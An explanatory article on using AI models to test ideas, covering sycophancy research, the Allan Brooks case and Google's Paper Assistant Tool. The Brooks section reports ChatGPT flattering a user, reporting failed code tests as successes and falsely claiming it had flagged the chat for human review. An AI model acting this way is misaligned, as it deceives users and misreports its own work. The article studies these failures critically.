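# Using AI to test ideas: how well models judge coherence, value and truth in human reasoning, and the risks of outsourcing thought

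## What it means to use an AI to test an idea

A language model is a computer system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat assistants that run on such models. People ask them for answers and for finished work, such as letters or computer code. Some people also use them to test ideas, by pasting in an argument, a business plan, a proof or a research proposal and asking what is wrong with it.

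Someone who uses an AI to test an idea already holds a position and asks the model to criticize it, rather than asking for an answer or a draft. They still have work to do after the model replies, because they must accept each objection, rebut it or change the plan to meet it. Writers often call an AI in this role a sparring partner, after the training opponent in boxing. Herrmann (2026), in *AI as a Sparring Partner*, suggests that users describe a solution and then ask for the arguments against it, ask whether it leaves anything out, or tell the model to "convince me that I am wrong". In the University of Göttingen's *AI as a Sparring Partner*, an interview about a study of how people work with chat models, the business professor Martin Adam gives similar advice and adds that the model may supply objections and other points of view, but the person should still be the one to evaluate them.

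In practice, people can easily go from testing their work with a model to having the model do it for them. For example, a writer might ask what is wrong with a paragraph and then accept the model's rewrite.

### Coherence, truth and value

Suppose a city councillor wants to cut traffic by making the buses free. In her first draft, she argues that fares keep drivers in their cars, so many drivers will switch to the bus if the city abolishes fares. She proposes that the city put on extra buses to carry them and pay for these buses out of ticket sales.

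Reasoning is coherent if its parts are consistent and its conclusion follows from the reasons given for it. The draft fails this test because it relies on ticket revenue, which free buses don't produce. A careful reader can find this fault without knowing anything about the city. The councillor removes the contradiction by funding the buses with a new parking charge instead.

Truth is whether a claim is correct, however good or bad the argument for it. The repaired draft still rests on the claim that fares keep drivers in their cars. But drivers may avoid the bus because it takes twice as long, and the new passengers may be people who used to walk. In that case the reasoning is coherent, but free buses don't reduce traffic. Nobody can discover this by rereading the draft; somebody has to question passengers or count cars. A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. A colleague who argues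 that free buses will cut traffic because the mayor likes them has given a hopeless argument for a claim that may well be correct.

An idea's value is how worthwhile it is to pursue, given its importance, its novelty and its chance of working. Suppose fares do matter and the scheme would take one car in a hundred off the road. If spending the same money on bus lanes would take off five, the city should turn down the councillor's plan, even though it is coherent and built on true claims. An idea can also have value before anyone knows whether it works. A three-month trial on two routes might be well worth the cost because the councillor is unsure about the drivers.

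Someone who asks "Is this a good plan?" is asking about all of this at once, and can mistake a reply that deals with only part of it for a complete one. For example, a model might check the draft for contradictions and find none, without having checked anything about the drivers.

### Critiques and verdicts

A critique is an objection to a piece of reasoning, with grounds that the reader can check. A verdict is an overall judgement of whether an idea is sound or whether it is better than another. Chat models produce both, often in the same reply.

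If the model's criticism is that the extra buses depend on ticket sales, the councillor can confirm it by looking at her own draft. If the criticism is that the new passengers may be former pedestrians, she can check that too, with a survey or an afternoon spent on other cities' figures. If the output is a verdict of "strong" and a score of eight out of ten, she has nothing to look up. Whether she should trust the score depends on the model's record with similar plans, including its false-positive rate, the share of bad ideas that it approves.

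Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, defend the related claim that in philosophy, people can judge a single argument more easily, and with less dispute, than they can judge the conclusion. Their example is utilitarianism, the moral theory on which the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Hardly anyone would claim to have settled whether it is correct. One objection is that the theory breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. If the person defending it has limited it to finite cases, a reader can see that the objection is nearly irrelevant without deciding whether utilitarianism is correct. Cooper and colleagues admit that they have no theoretical justification for their claim, but they observe that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, while both sides often agree on which arguments matter.

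This gives some reason to ask a model for objections before asking it for a score. This protection is easy to overrate, though, because checking objections takes effort and people skip it. A confident but mistaken objection can lead someone to abandon a good idea if they don't know enough to answer it. The model may also leave out serious faults. A councillor who gets back two small faults will probably conclude that her plan has no large ones, even though the model never gave that verdict.

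### Questions that someone can check

Researchers usually test a judge, human or machine, by scoring it against the ground truth, the accepted correct answer. Sums and computer programs have one. What Cooper and colleagues call conceptual questions have no ground truth within reach and no agreed method for finding it, so people can make progress only by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, while experiments can settle whether a certain chemical causes cancer. To test a judge on conceptual questions, researchers have to use expert opinion in place of the ground truth.

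Many practical matters contain both kinds. A city can measure how free buses affect traffic, but it can only argue about whether it is fair to make motorists pay for other people's rides.

The distinction matters for chat models because of how developers make them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next piece of a text. This takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad range of information. That presumably includes both good and bad arguments, since the training text contains both.

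Developers then refine the model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. In one method, people compare replies, and developers train a second model (a "reward model") to predict which replies people will prefer. Its scores guide further training of the first model. This method works for any subject, but it rewards replies for being preferred, and people tend to like agreement. It can therefore encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

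The other method uses tasks with checkable answers, chiefly mathematics and code. A simple program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the code to see whether it works, and rewards the model accordingly. Developers can easily repeat this check a vast number of times, and flattery doesn't affect the result. Nobody can write such a program to check answers about free will or a city's transport strategy.

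Chat models should therefore be better at proofs and code than at philosophy or strategy. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes as a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, likewise attribute models' relative weakness on unverifiable tasks to a shortage of reliable feedback. Observations of AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves, fit this pattern. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) how agents inside AI companies finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. The same agents did significantly worse on problems that required strategic judgement.

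All of that concerns doing tasks, and judging someone else's work is a different skill. A program that checks only the final answer will reward a model that reached the right number through bad reasoning. Such training may well help a model find a flaw in someone else's proof, but it does not directly reward finding one. That the training improves judgement is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one.

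Both kinds of training also affect performance outside their own subjects. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. Before training, the model solved 71.6% of the problems on a standard mathematics test but won only 4.3% of comparisons on a conversation test, in which another model picks the better of two replies.

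| Training | Mathematics test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics problems, reward for correct answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Open-ended chat, reward from a model of human preferences | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checkable answers improved conversation, but less than half as much as preference training did. Surprisingly, preference training improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics itself. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good model of human preferences may already contain some information about what is correct. The conversation scores are less encouraging for the councillor than they look, because they measure which reply a judge liked better, and a judge can like a reply that is wrong about a bad plan.

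Training may reduce some of the weakness on uncheckable questions. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how a mid-sized open model rated critiques of philosophical and strategic arguments. Of 58 AI-written critiques that an expert considered nearly worthless, the model gave 29% a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it scored none of them that high. The 29% probably overstates the problem, since the people who assembled the critiques had selected them partly for being hard for AI judges. The improvement held up when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it did not come from memorising phrases. The model seems to have been able to tell more of the bad critiques from the good ones than its first scores suggested, but lacked feedback on the task. That feedback is hard to get because experts have to provide it one judgement at a time.

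### Where the idea came from

People hoped that computers might improve human reasoning long before chat models existed. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a research programme for improving people's ability to understand and solve complex problems. He imagined an architect working at a screen with a computer he called a "clerk". The architect designs a building on a hillside, and the clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

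In another passage, which comes closer to testing ideas, a user types in the statements that make up an argument and marks which other statements each one depends on. The user can then ask "How come?" about any statement to see what supports it, or "So what?" to see what depends on it. The computer can also draw the argument as a network of dots and lines. But the person makes every link and decides which supports matter most. Engelbart's system could have shown the councillor that her extra buses depended on ticket sales, but she would have had to notice for herself that there would be no tickets.

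In later proposals, the machine helps notice problems with an idea. Herrmann points to the "critiquing systems" of the 1990s as an early discussion of software that challenges its user. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) go further and call for "thought partners", whose jobs include criticizing ideas. They define a thought partner as a system that understands the user's goals, limits and mistaken beliefs, behaves in ways the user can follow, and shares with the user an accurate picture of the world. They doubt that training larger language models on more human text will reliably produce such a partner, and would prefer that engineers build in explicit models of the user and the world. The paper doesn't test whether people think better with such a partner.

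Herrmann, who works on human-centred computing at Ruhr University Bochum, reviewed what researchers meant by an AI sparring partner. He searched publications from 2015 to 2024 and found 650 papers. He excluded 353 with less than one citation a year, then discarded irrelevant ones, which left 16 that dealt with the idea in any depth. He concluded that researchers often propose the role but have not systematically analysed or defined it. Some use "coach" or "tutor" as another word for it, while others treat a coach as something different. His search required the phrase "sparring partner", so it would have missed work on the same activity under another name, but he did find that people who use the phrase use it inconsistently.

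Herrmann borrows from sport to define an AI sparring partner as partly cooperative and partly competitive, and as chosen or adjusted so that it neither overwhelms the user nor makes things too easy. Users should either improve or find out that they are better than the AI. The sparring can be explicit, as when a user tells the model to attack a plan, or implicit, as when a user has the model solve a problem and then tries to beat its solution.

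For Herrmann, the exercise is meant to make a person more capable. The councillor mostly wants a better bus plan, and she could get one while losing some of her own ability to find the next mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. The councillor could also end up with polished arguments for a plan that will not work, and more confidence in it than before. Testing ideas on an AI therefore raises the questions of how well the AI judges them and how relying on it affects the person.

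## ChatGPT and the user who believed he had made a mathematical discovery

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from a town near Toronto, spent about 300 hours discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. The theory had no merit, but ChatGPT repeatedly told him it was sound, and he came to believe that he could break the encryption that protects the world's banks. He gave the transcripts to the New York Times, which reported on them that August in an article that also appears as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, retold the story after Brooks had sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Brooks voiced his doubts, demanded proof and eventually got a second opinion, which is much of what a careful person would do when testing an idea on an AI.

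### Three weeks in May

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about the digits of pi with his eight-year-old son, and later he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation moved on to physics. Brooks remarked that mathematicians seemed to be taking a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who read the transcript for the Times, saw this as the point where ChatGPT's replies changed from plain and accurate to flattering. By Milton's count, ChatGPT told Brooks that he had "pierced the veil" 36 messages after his first question about pi.

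Brooks then wondered whether numbers might change over time. ChatGPT built this into a theory, named it "chronoarithmics" and listed uses for it in logistics, cryptography and quantum physics. Brooks had not finished high school and was doubtful. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. A week in, he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in some role-play that existed only inside their conversation, and it said it was not. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times in all, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

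Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to test the theory on encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. Brooks couldn't read the code. The Times showed some of the material to Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, who noticed that it mixed technical and looser meanings of the same words. He added that language models often cheat when asked for code to verify a claim. Mathematics and code are easy to check, but that didn't help Brooks because he relied on ChatGPT to check its own claims.

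At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks wrote to warn security agencies and cryptographers, but almost nobody answered. ChatGPT explained the silence as a sign of how serious his findings were, and told him that surveillance by a national security agency was "now probable". He began peering through the curtains before leaving the house. The claims grew to include a levitation machine and a decoded message from aliens.

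A second consultation with Gemini, Google's model, ended Brooks's belief in his discovery. About a week earlier, he had asked it about his theory in terms he later recognised as leading, and it had replied that if the theory worked, he would be a genius of an almost unprecedented kind. That may well be correct, and it leaves open whether the theory works, but Brooks found it comforting. On 24 May he opened a new chat, described the discovery neutrally as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour he pasted each model's replies into the other, until ChatGPT agreed with Gemini.

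The Times reporters tested whether Gemini was simply the better judge. They gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation, each of fewer than 20 messages, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and had each model write the next reply. Both models encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the story the excerpt began. The reporters concluded that Gemini had answered him correctly because he had given it the whole fantastic story at once, in a first message. Milton's account suggests that the wording mattered too, since Gemini's flattering first answer also came outside the long conversation.

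Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, later studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He ran them through classifiers (programs that label text automatically) that OpenAI had developed with MIT to detect this kind of behaviour. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that the user was unique. Milton gives the figures as 86% and 91%, and says they come from a single conversation of just over 200 messages, a small part of an exchange of more than a million words. So much agreement would have been harmless if Brooks had been right, which the classifiers don't measure, but their results could have prompted somebody at OpenAI to review the conversation.

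Adler also found that ChatGPT kept telling Brooks what he wanted to hear after he stopped believing the theory. When Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, it replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review. Adler said in an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) that OpenAI had confirmed to him that ChatGPT had no means of doing this. ChatGPT's admission that the mathematics was false doesn't show that it had become more reliable, because Brooks wanted that admission too.

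People disagree about how much of this was due to ChatGPT. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages for the Times, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, disagrees about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. His best friend, who saw only screenshots and messages, was also excited about the theory, so the material could persuade someone who was not losing sleep.

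### Why the model kept agreeing

Part of the explanation is that training on people's preferences can reward agreement. OpenAI had accidentally shown this two weeks before Brooks asked about pi. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after which the model flattered users so heavily that they complained. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

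According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no sycophancy test that could have resolved the disagreement, and it released the update based on the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

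The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a trial that changed only the thumbs-up reward. It is more revealing that users approved of a version OpenAI withdrew within days for being too agreeable. A company that asks people which reply they prefer may therefore not find out that its model flatters them. Brooks's conversation began after the withdrawal, so the flattery he received came from the older version, which OpenAI had restored because it was more balanced.

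ChatGPT got worse as the weeks went by, which ratings don't explain. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text so far, including its own earlier replies. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has already happened in the scene. Once ChatGPT had called the theory revolutionary, telling Brooks to get some sleep would not have fit the story. Its replies were coherent in the sense that they agreed with everything before them, but this made them less likely to be true. Starting a new chat may not help, because ChatGPT can draw on a user's past conversations. OpenAI has seen this memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

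The user's framing also affects the answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it just seems that way. The chatbot is likely to agree that they are, and just as likely to agree if asked whether they are getting shorter. A user can test for this by presenting an idea in one chat and its opposite in another. If the model praises both, its praise is not evidence that the idea is good.

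A more rational person might not have escaped either. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even an "ideal Bayesian", someone who revises every belief by exactly the right amount when new evidence comes in, can spiral into a delusion. In the model, the user mentions a hunch and the AI affirms it. The user then becomes more confident and offers a bolder version, which the AI also affirms.

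Repeated endorsements from a chatbot can quickly make someone overconfident. Suppose a man gives his own theory one chance in 1,000 of being right, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse a true theory as a false one. If he also treats its endorsements as independent, each one doubles the odds. After ten, he would think the theory about as likely to be true as not, and after twenty he would be 99.9% sure. But his assumptions are wrong, because a model that endorses true and false theories alike gives him no evidence, and repeated answers from one conversation, of which Brooks got more than fifty, are not independent opinions.

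### How common sycophancy is, and what it does to people

One man's transcript can't show how a model treats most users. Researchers have measured this by changing what the user says and keeping everything else the same. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked chat assistants for feedback on texts such as arguments and poems. The same text got warmer feedback when the user claimed to like it or to have written it, and colder feedback when the user claimed to dislike it.

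Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice instead. They measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do, and reported that the models did so 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average. In another test, the models read statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and endorsed 47% of those on which they took an explicit position.

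If the forum's verdicts are right, 51% is an alarming false-positive rate. But the models had to answer the Reddit posts with a bare verdict, and a judge choosing at random would also have sided with half of the posters, so the figure alone can't show whether the models were flattering users or judging poorly. For the harmful acts, the 47% covers only the statements on which the models took an explicit position, about a fifth of the total. When Cheng and colleagues included vaguer replies, the models still endorsed users' actions far more than people did.

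They then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, to test how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI-written reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table compares participants who got sycophantic replies with those who did not.

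| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its label significantly affected these two ratings, so telling people that they are reading an AI's opinion is unlikely to protect them. In an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use the model again. They were also about as likely to call the sycophantic model objective or fair as the other model, so someone who wants an honest opinion may not notice that they are getting a sycophantic one.

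The live-chat experiment probably exaggerates the effect of flattery. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No group talked to a model that weighed the case on its merits, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the second chatbot's criticism. Participants reported their intentions right after the chat, so we don't know whether they later apologised.

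Political opinions seem to respond similarly. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants first stated their view on an issue such as gun control and how certain they were of it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to conditions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their confidence. They also raised people's opinion of themselves relative to the average person, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, and people enjoyed them because of the validation. A sycophantic chatbot only has to agree with people to have these effects, whereas in deliberate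 persuasion a chatbot argues for something that the person doesn't yet believe.

Neither study tested people's theories or research plans, though models do approve many weak research proposals. Someone with a business plan might be more sceptical of praise than someone in a quarrel, since a bad plan will eventually lose money, but Brooks's case gives little reason to count on that.

Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025. OpenAI designed GPT-5, released that August, to be less sycophantic, but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that it still showed sycophancy and delusional content. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and had a language model label each message. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o and about 12% were with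 GPT-5, too few to compare the two. The more recent *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* quotes Gemini 3 Pro's reply to a proposal for a paper on sycophantic AI. The model called the topic "strong, timely, and high-impact", which may be fair, but a user who always hears such praise can't tell whether it is.

Averaged across these 19 people, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. That broad category includes restating what the user had said, which good listeners also do. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, which is closer to what happened to Brooks. Conversations tended to run longer after these messages, although that may be because excited users both attract more praise and keep talking. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than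 light.

Because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had already come to harm, their study can't show how common such cases are. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Many of them would presumably have been ill without ChatGPT. The estimate also leaves out people who are mentally well but think too highly of a mediocre idea, and there are probably far more of them.

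### Are people any better as critics?

Other people may also be poor judges of such a person's ideas, though asking them is the obvious advice. On an online forum about reasoning and AI, one user posted a half-satirical warning to people whom chatbots had praised until they could no longer tell which of their ideas were good. The user advised them to stop talking to robots and find real people who would tell them when they were being stupid. A commenter replied that most people are bad at this too. In the commenter's view, people are less positive than an AI, but their opinions have little to do with whether an idea is good, and it is harder to get them to explain their reasons. The commenter thought that talk can filter ideas only lightly, and that eventually one has to try them out.

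The poster conceded immediately, then admitted with some embarrassment that they had abandoned their main point after one reasonable objection and had asked an AI how to word the response.

The commenter is right about a lot. Gemini helped Brooks more in a few minutes than any of the people he asked had in weeks. The friends he sent screenshots to were enthusiastic. His older brother told him to snap out of it, but gave him no mathematical reason to. The experts, who could have given him one, mostly didn't answer.

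Still, a chatbot's praise may be weaker evidence than a friend's. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the critic approves of good ideas than of bad ones. Suppose that one in ten of a person's ideas is good, and that a chatbot praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Its praise raises the chance that an idea is good from 10% to 10.5%. A friend with mediocre judgement, who likes 60% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad, raises it to 14%. If three such friends approve independently, it reaches 27%. Asking the chatbot three times in the same conversation adds almost nothing, because whatever made it approve the first time still applies. Telling it to be brutal doesn't solve the problem either, since condemning nearly every idea is no more informative than praising nearly every idea.

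These numbers are invented, and some people's friends are surely worse than that. Friends are also less independent than they look if, like Brooks's, they are reading what the chatbot wrote. But people get bored, which is an advantage that doesn't depend on their judgement. No friend would have discussed chronoarithmics for 300 hours, and a friend who changes the subject gives the enthusiast a chance to cool down. Another commenter on the forum reported that its moderators heard from about 20 people a day who believed they had found important patterns with an AI, most of which made little sense. The commenter advised these people to get some distance from language models altogether, rather than look for a better way to question them.

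The advice to try things out is sound if the test takes place outside the conversation. Brooks thought he had tested his theory, and ChatGPT had told him the tests succeeded. A cryptography expert who answered one of his messages once offered him a real test, sending him puzzles to crack with the new mathematics. Someone who can break the world's encryption should be able to solve such puzzles, so failing would show Brooks that his method didn't work, without his having to trust anyone's opinion.

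## Google's paper-checking tool at two research conferences

Brooks could not read the code ChatGPT wrote for him, so he had no way to judge its claims about the results. Researchers who write proofs are better placed to use an AI critic. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Google offered thousands of them its Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) for papers they were about to submit to two computer science conferences. PAT runs on Google's Gemini models and lists possible mistakes and improvements for a draft.

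The conferences were STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, where papers consist largely of proofs, and ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, where many papers report experiments. Both choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers read each submission and advise the organisers on whether to accept it. PAT had no part in that process. Authors requested its report before the deadline and reviewers never saw it, so an author could show PAT a shaky proof without hurting the paper's chances. STOC's *Experimental Program* also promised that nobody would store the papers or train models on them.

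### How the tool checks a paper

In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain that they wanted a more elaborate method than giving a model the whole paper and asking for errors, because a model can handle only so much text at once, including the text it produces as it reasons. Checking every proof in a long paper can exceed that limit.

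Asking the same question many times gives authors many objections to read for each critical error found. If each attempt produces ten objections and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, ten attempts will produce about 100 objections, with one of them critical on average. The attempts may also cover the same pages repeatedly and neglect others.

PAT splits the work among several agents. One divides the paper into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments, and gives more computing power to harder segments, so a dense proof gets more than an introduction. Other agents then review the segments in depth, using the whole paper for context. A final agent merges their findings into one report, removes duplicates and searches the web to check that the papers and theorems mentioned in the report exist.

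STOC authors got an earlier version of the tool that checked only mathematical rigour. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) explain in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that the model explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them before answering. They say this reduces hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes invent. This is presumably because a mistake in one line of reasoning is unlikely to recur in all the others.

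Jayaram and colleagues tested the later design on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. These contained 29 errors in equations or proofs that had led to published corrections or retractions. PAT found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single request to the same underlying model found 16 (55.2%). In one paper on abstract geometry, the single request missed a false claim, while PAT produced a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The test did not count any false objections that either method raised. The errors were also public by then, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

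### What the authors reported

By the end of the STOC experiment, authors had opted in more than 80% of the papers submitted by then. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that PAT reviewed about 4,500 papers at ICML between 14 and 26 January 2026, usually within half an hour. That is less than a fifth of the 24,371 submissions ICML received. Google has since offered the tool to authors at NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, as Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues announced in *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*.

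Many of the mistakes PAT found were small but mathematically significant, such as a missing absolute-value sign or an inequality pointing the wrong way. Some were much worse. One author said that PAT had found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months, and that fixing it took seven or eight pages of new material. Another learned that the proof of a lemma (a minor result used to prove a larger one) was invalid, or incoherent in the terms used earlier, although the lemma was true. For ICML papers, PAT also suggested missing experiments and pointed out factors that might distort the results.

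Jayaram and colleagues report these survey results:

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found it very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Said it made the paper clearer | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Said it found a theory gap that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
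| Ran new experiments because of it | – | 31% |

PAT also raised false alarms. It misread some PDF files and made mistakes about dates because the model's knowledge was outdated. Jayaram and colleagues say they have dealt with both problems. PAT also sometimes marks correct proofs as wrong, a more serious problem that they are still working on. The STOC organisers had warned authors about one likely cause. Specialists often rely on "folklore", results that everyone in the field knows and nobody bothers to prove. A model that lacks this background may flag a gap where experts see none.

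### A flaw in a cryptography paper

The authors' testimonials are too short for an outsider to assess. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes one error in enough detail to follow. A Google model found it in a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review) by the cryptographers Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, who later helped write the account of their mistake.

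The preprint was about SNARGs, which are short certificates that a long computation has the claimed result. A phone could use one to check a server's answer to a heavy calculation much faster than it could redo the calculation. The certificate is useful only if nobody can forge one for a false result. Guan and Yogev claimed to have built SNARGs for a very broad class of problems using only the standard assumption that a mathematical problem called "learning with errors" is hard to solve. Cryptographers have wanted such a construction for decades.

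Their method uses random values to compress a long proof into a short digest, which they call a shadow. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, meaning that two valid proofs that look the same in the part under examination must have identical shadows for every choice of random values. The construction later in the preprint guaranteed only that the shadows would match with high probability, so they might still differ for a few bad random values.

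Very rare failures are often acceptable in computing because they almost never happen by chance, but an attacker can search for them deliberately. An attacker who found one of the bad values could break the link between a proof and its shadow, then forge a certificate for a false statement. Guan and Yogev's security proof assumed that each shadow was unique. Only perfect consistency could guarantee that, so their main theorem did not follow.

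The researchers told the model to write a review of the proof, look for mistakes in that review, revise it, and repeat the process. They had found that simply asking a model to check a proof often produces superficial reviews or invented errors. The final review still contained some less relevant objections. Two other cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, examined it and confirmed that the flaw was fatal. Guan and Yogev agreed and added a note in red to their paper.

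Any cryptographer can verify this critique by comparing the definition with the construction. The flaw shows only that this proof fails to establish such SNARGs, which may still be possible. Because Woodruff and colleagues chose to write about a success, readers can't tell from their account how often a model finds a flaw this deep, or how many hours experts spend dismissing false ones.

### Why satisfied authors don't prove that a tool is accurate

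More than 90% of the surveyed authors found PAT helpful, though far fewer thought its feedback was mostly factual. Both can be true because an expert can reject many bad objections and still be grateful for one that saves the paper. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that STOC authors used the reports this way, discarding the unhelpful comments and checking the rest. Someone who can't tell good objections from bad ones would get much less out of the same report.

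The surveys also can't be used to estimate what share of flawed proofs PAT fails to catch. If it misses a fatal flaw, the authors will probably be pleased with the clean report and say so.

The numbers also have problems. People who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer, and the first STOC results covered only authors who agreed to publication. Two accounts of the ICML survey disagree. The organisers' retrospective reported that 73.3% of 869 respondents found PAT very or mostly helpful, while the later paper reported 90.7% of 733. The two accounts must have counted the answers differently, because leaving out unhappy respondents could not raise the number of satisfied ones from about 637 to about 665.

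The question about theory gaps provides better evidence, since authors presumably don't spend over an hour repairing a proof unless they think something is wrong with it. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the figure was higher at ICML because its authors are less rigorous about proofs. According to the retrospective, the 35.4% applies only to authors whose papers contained theory.

To measure a tool's accuracy, researchers must check its objections and know which errors the papers contain. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did both for a different tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-5. One model lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and another tries to remove false alarms. The researchers examined 316 objections the tool raised about 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. Then they planted 90 errors in copies of five papers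 they had helped write, and the tool found 60% of the errors.

The tool's objections are therefore better evidence than a lack of objections. If a paper contains five errors and the tool has an independent 60% chance of catching each, it will catch all five only about 8% of the time. The true figures could differ, because the researchers were grading their own tool and planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The figures also don't apply directly to PAT, but an author would need figures like these to know how far to trust a clean report.

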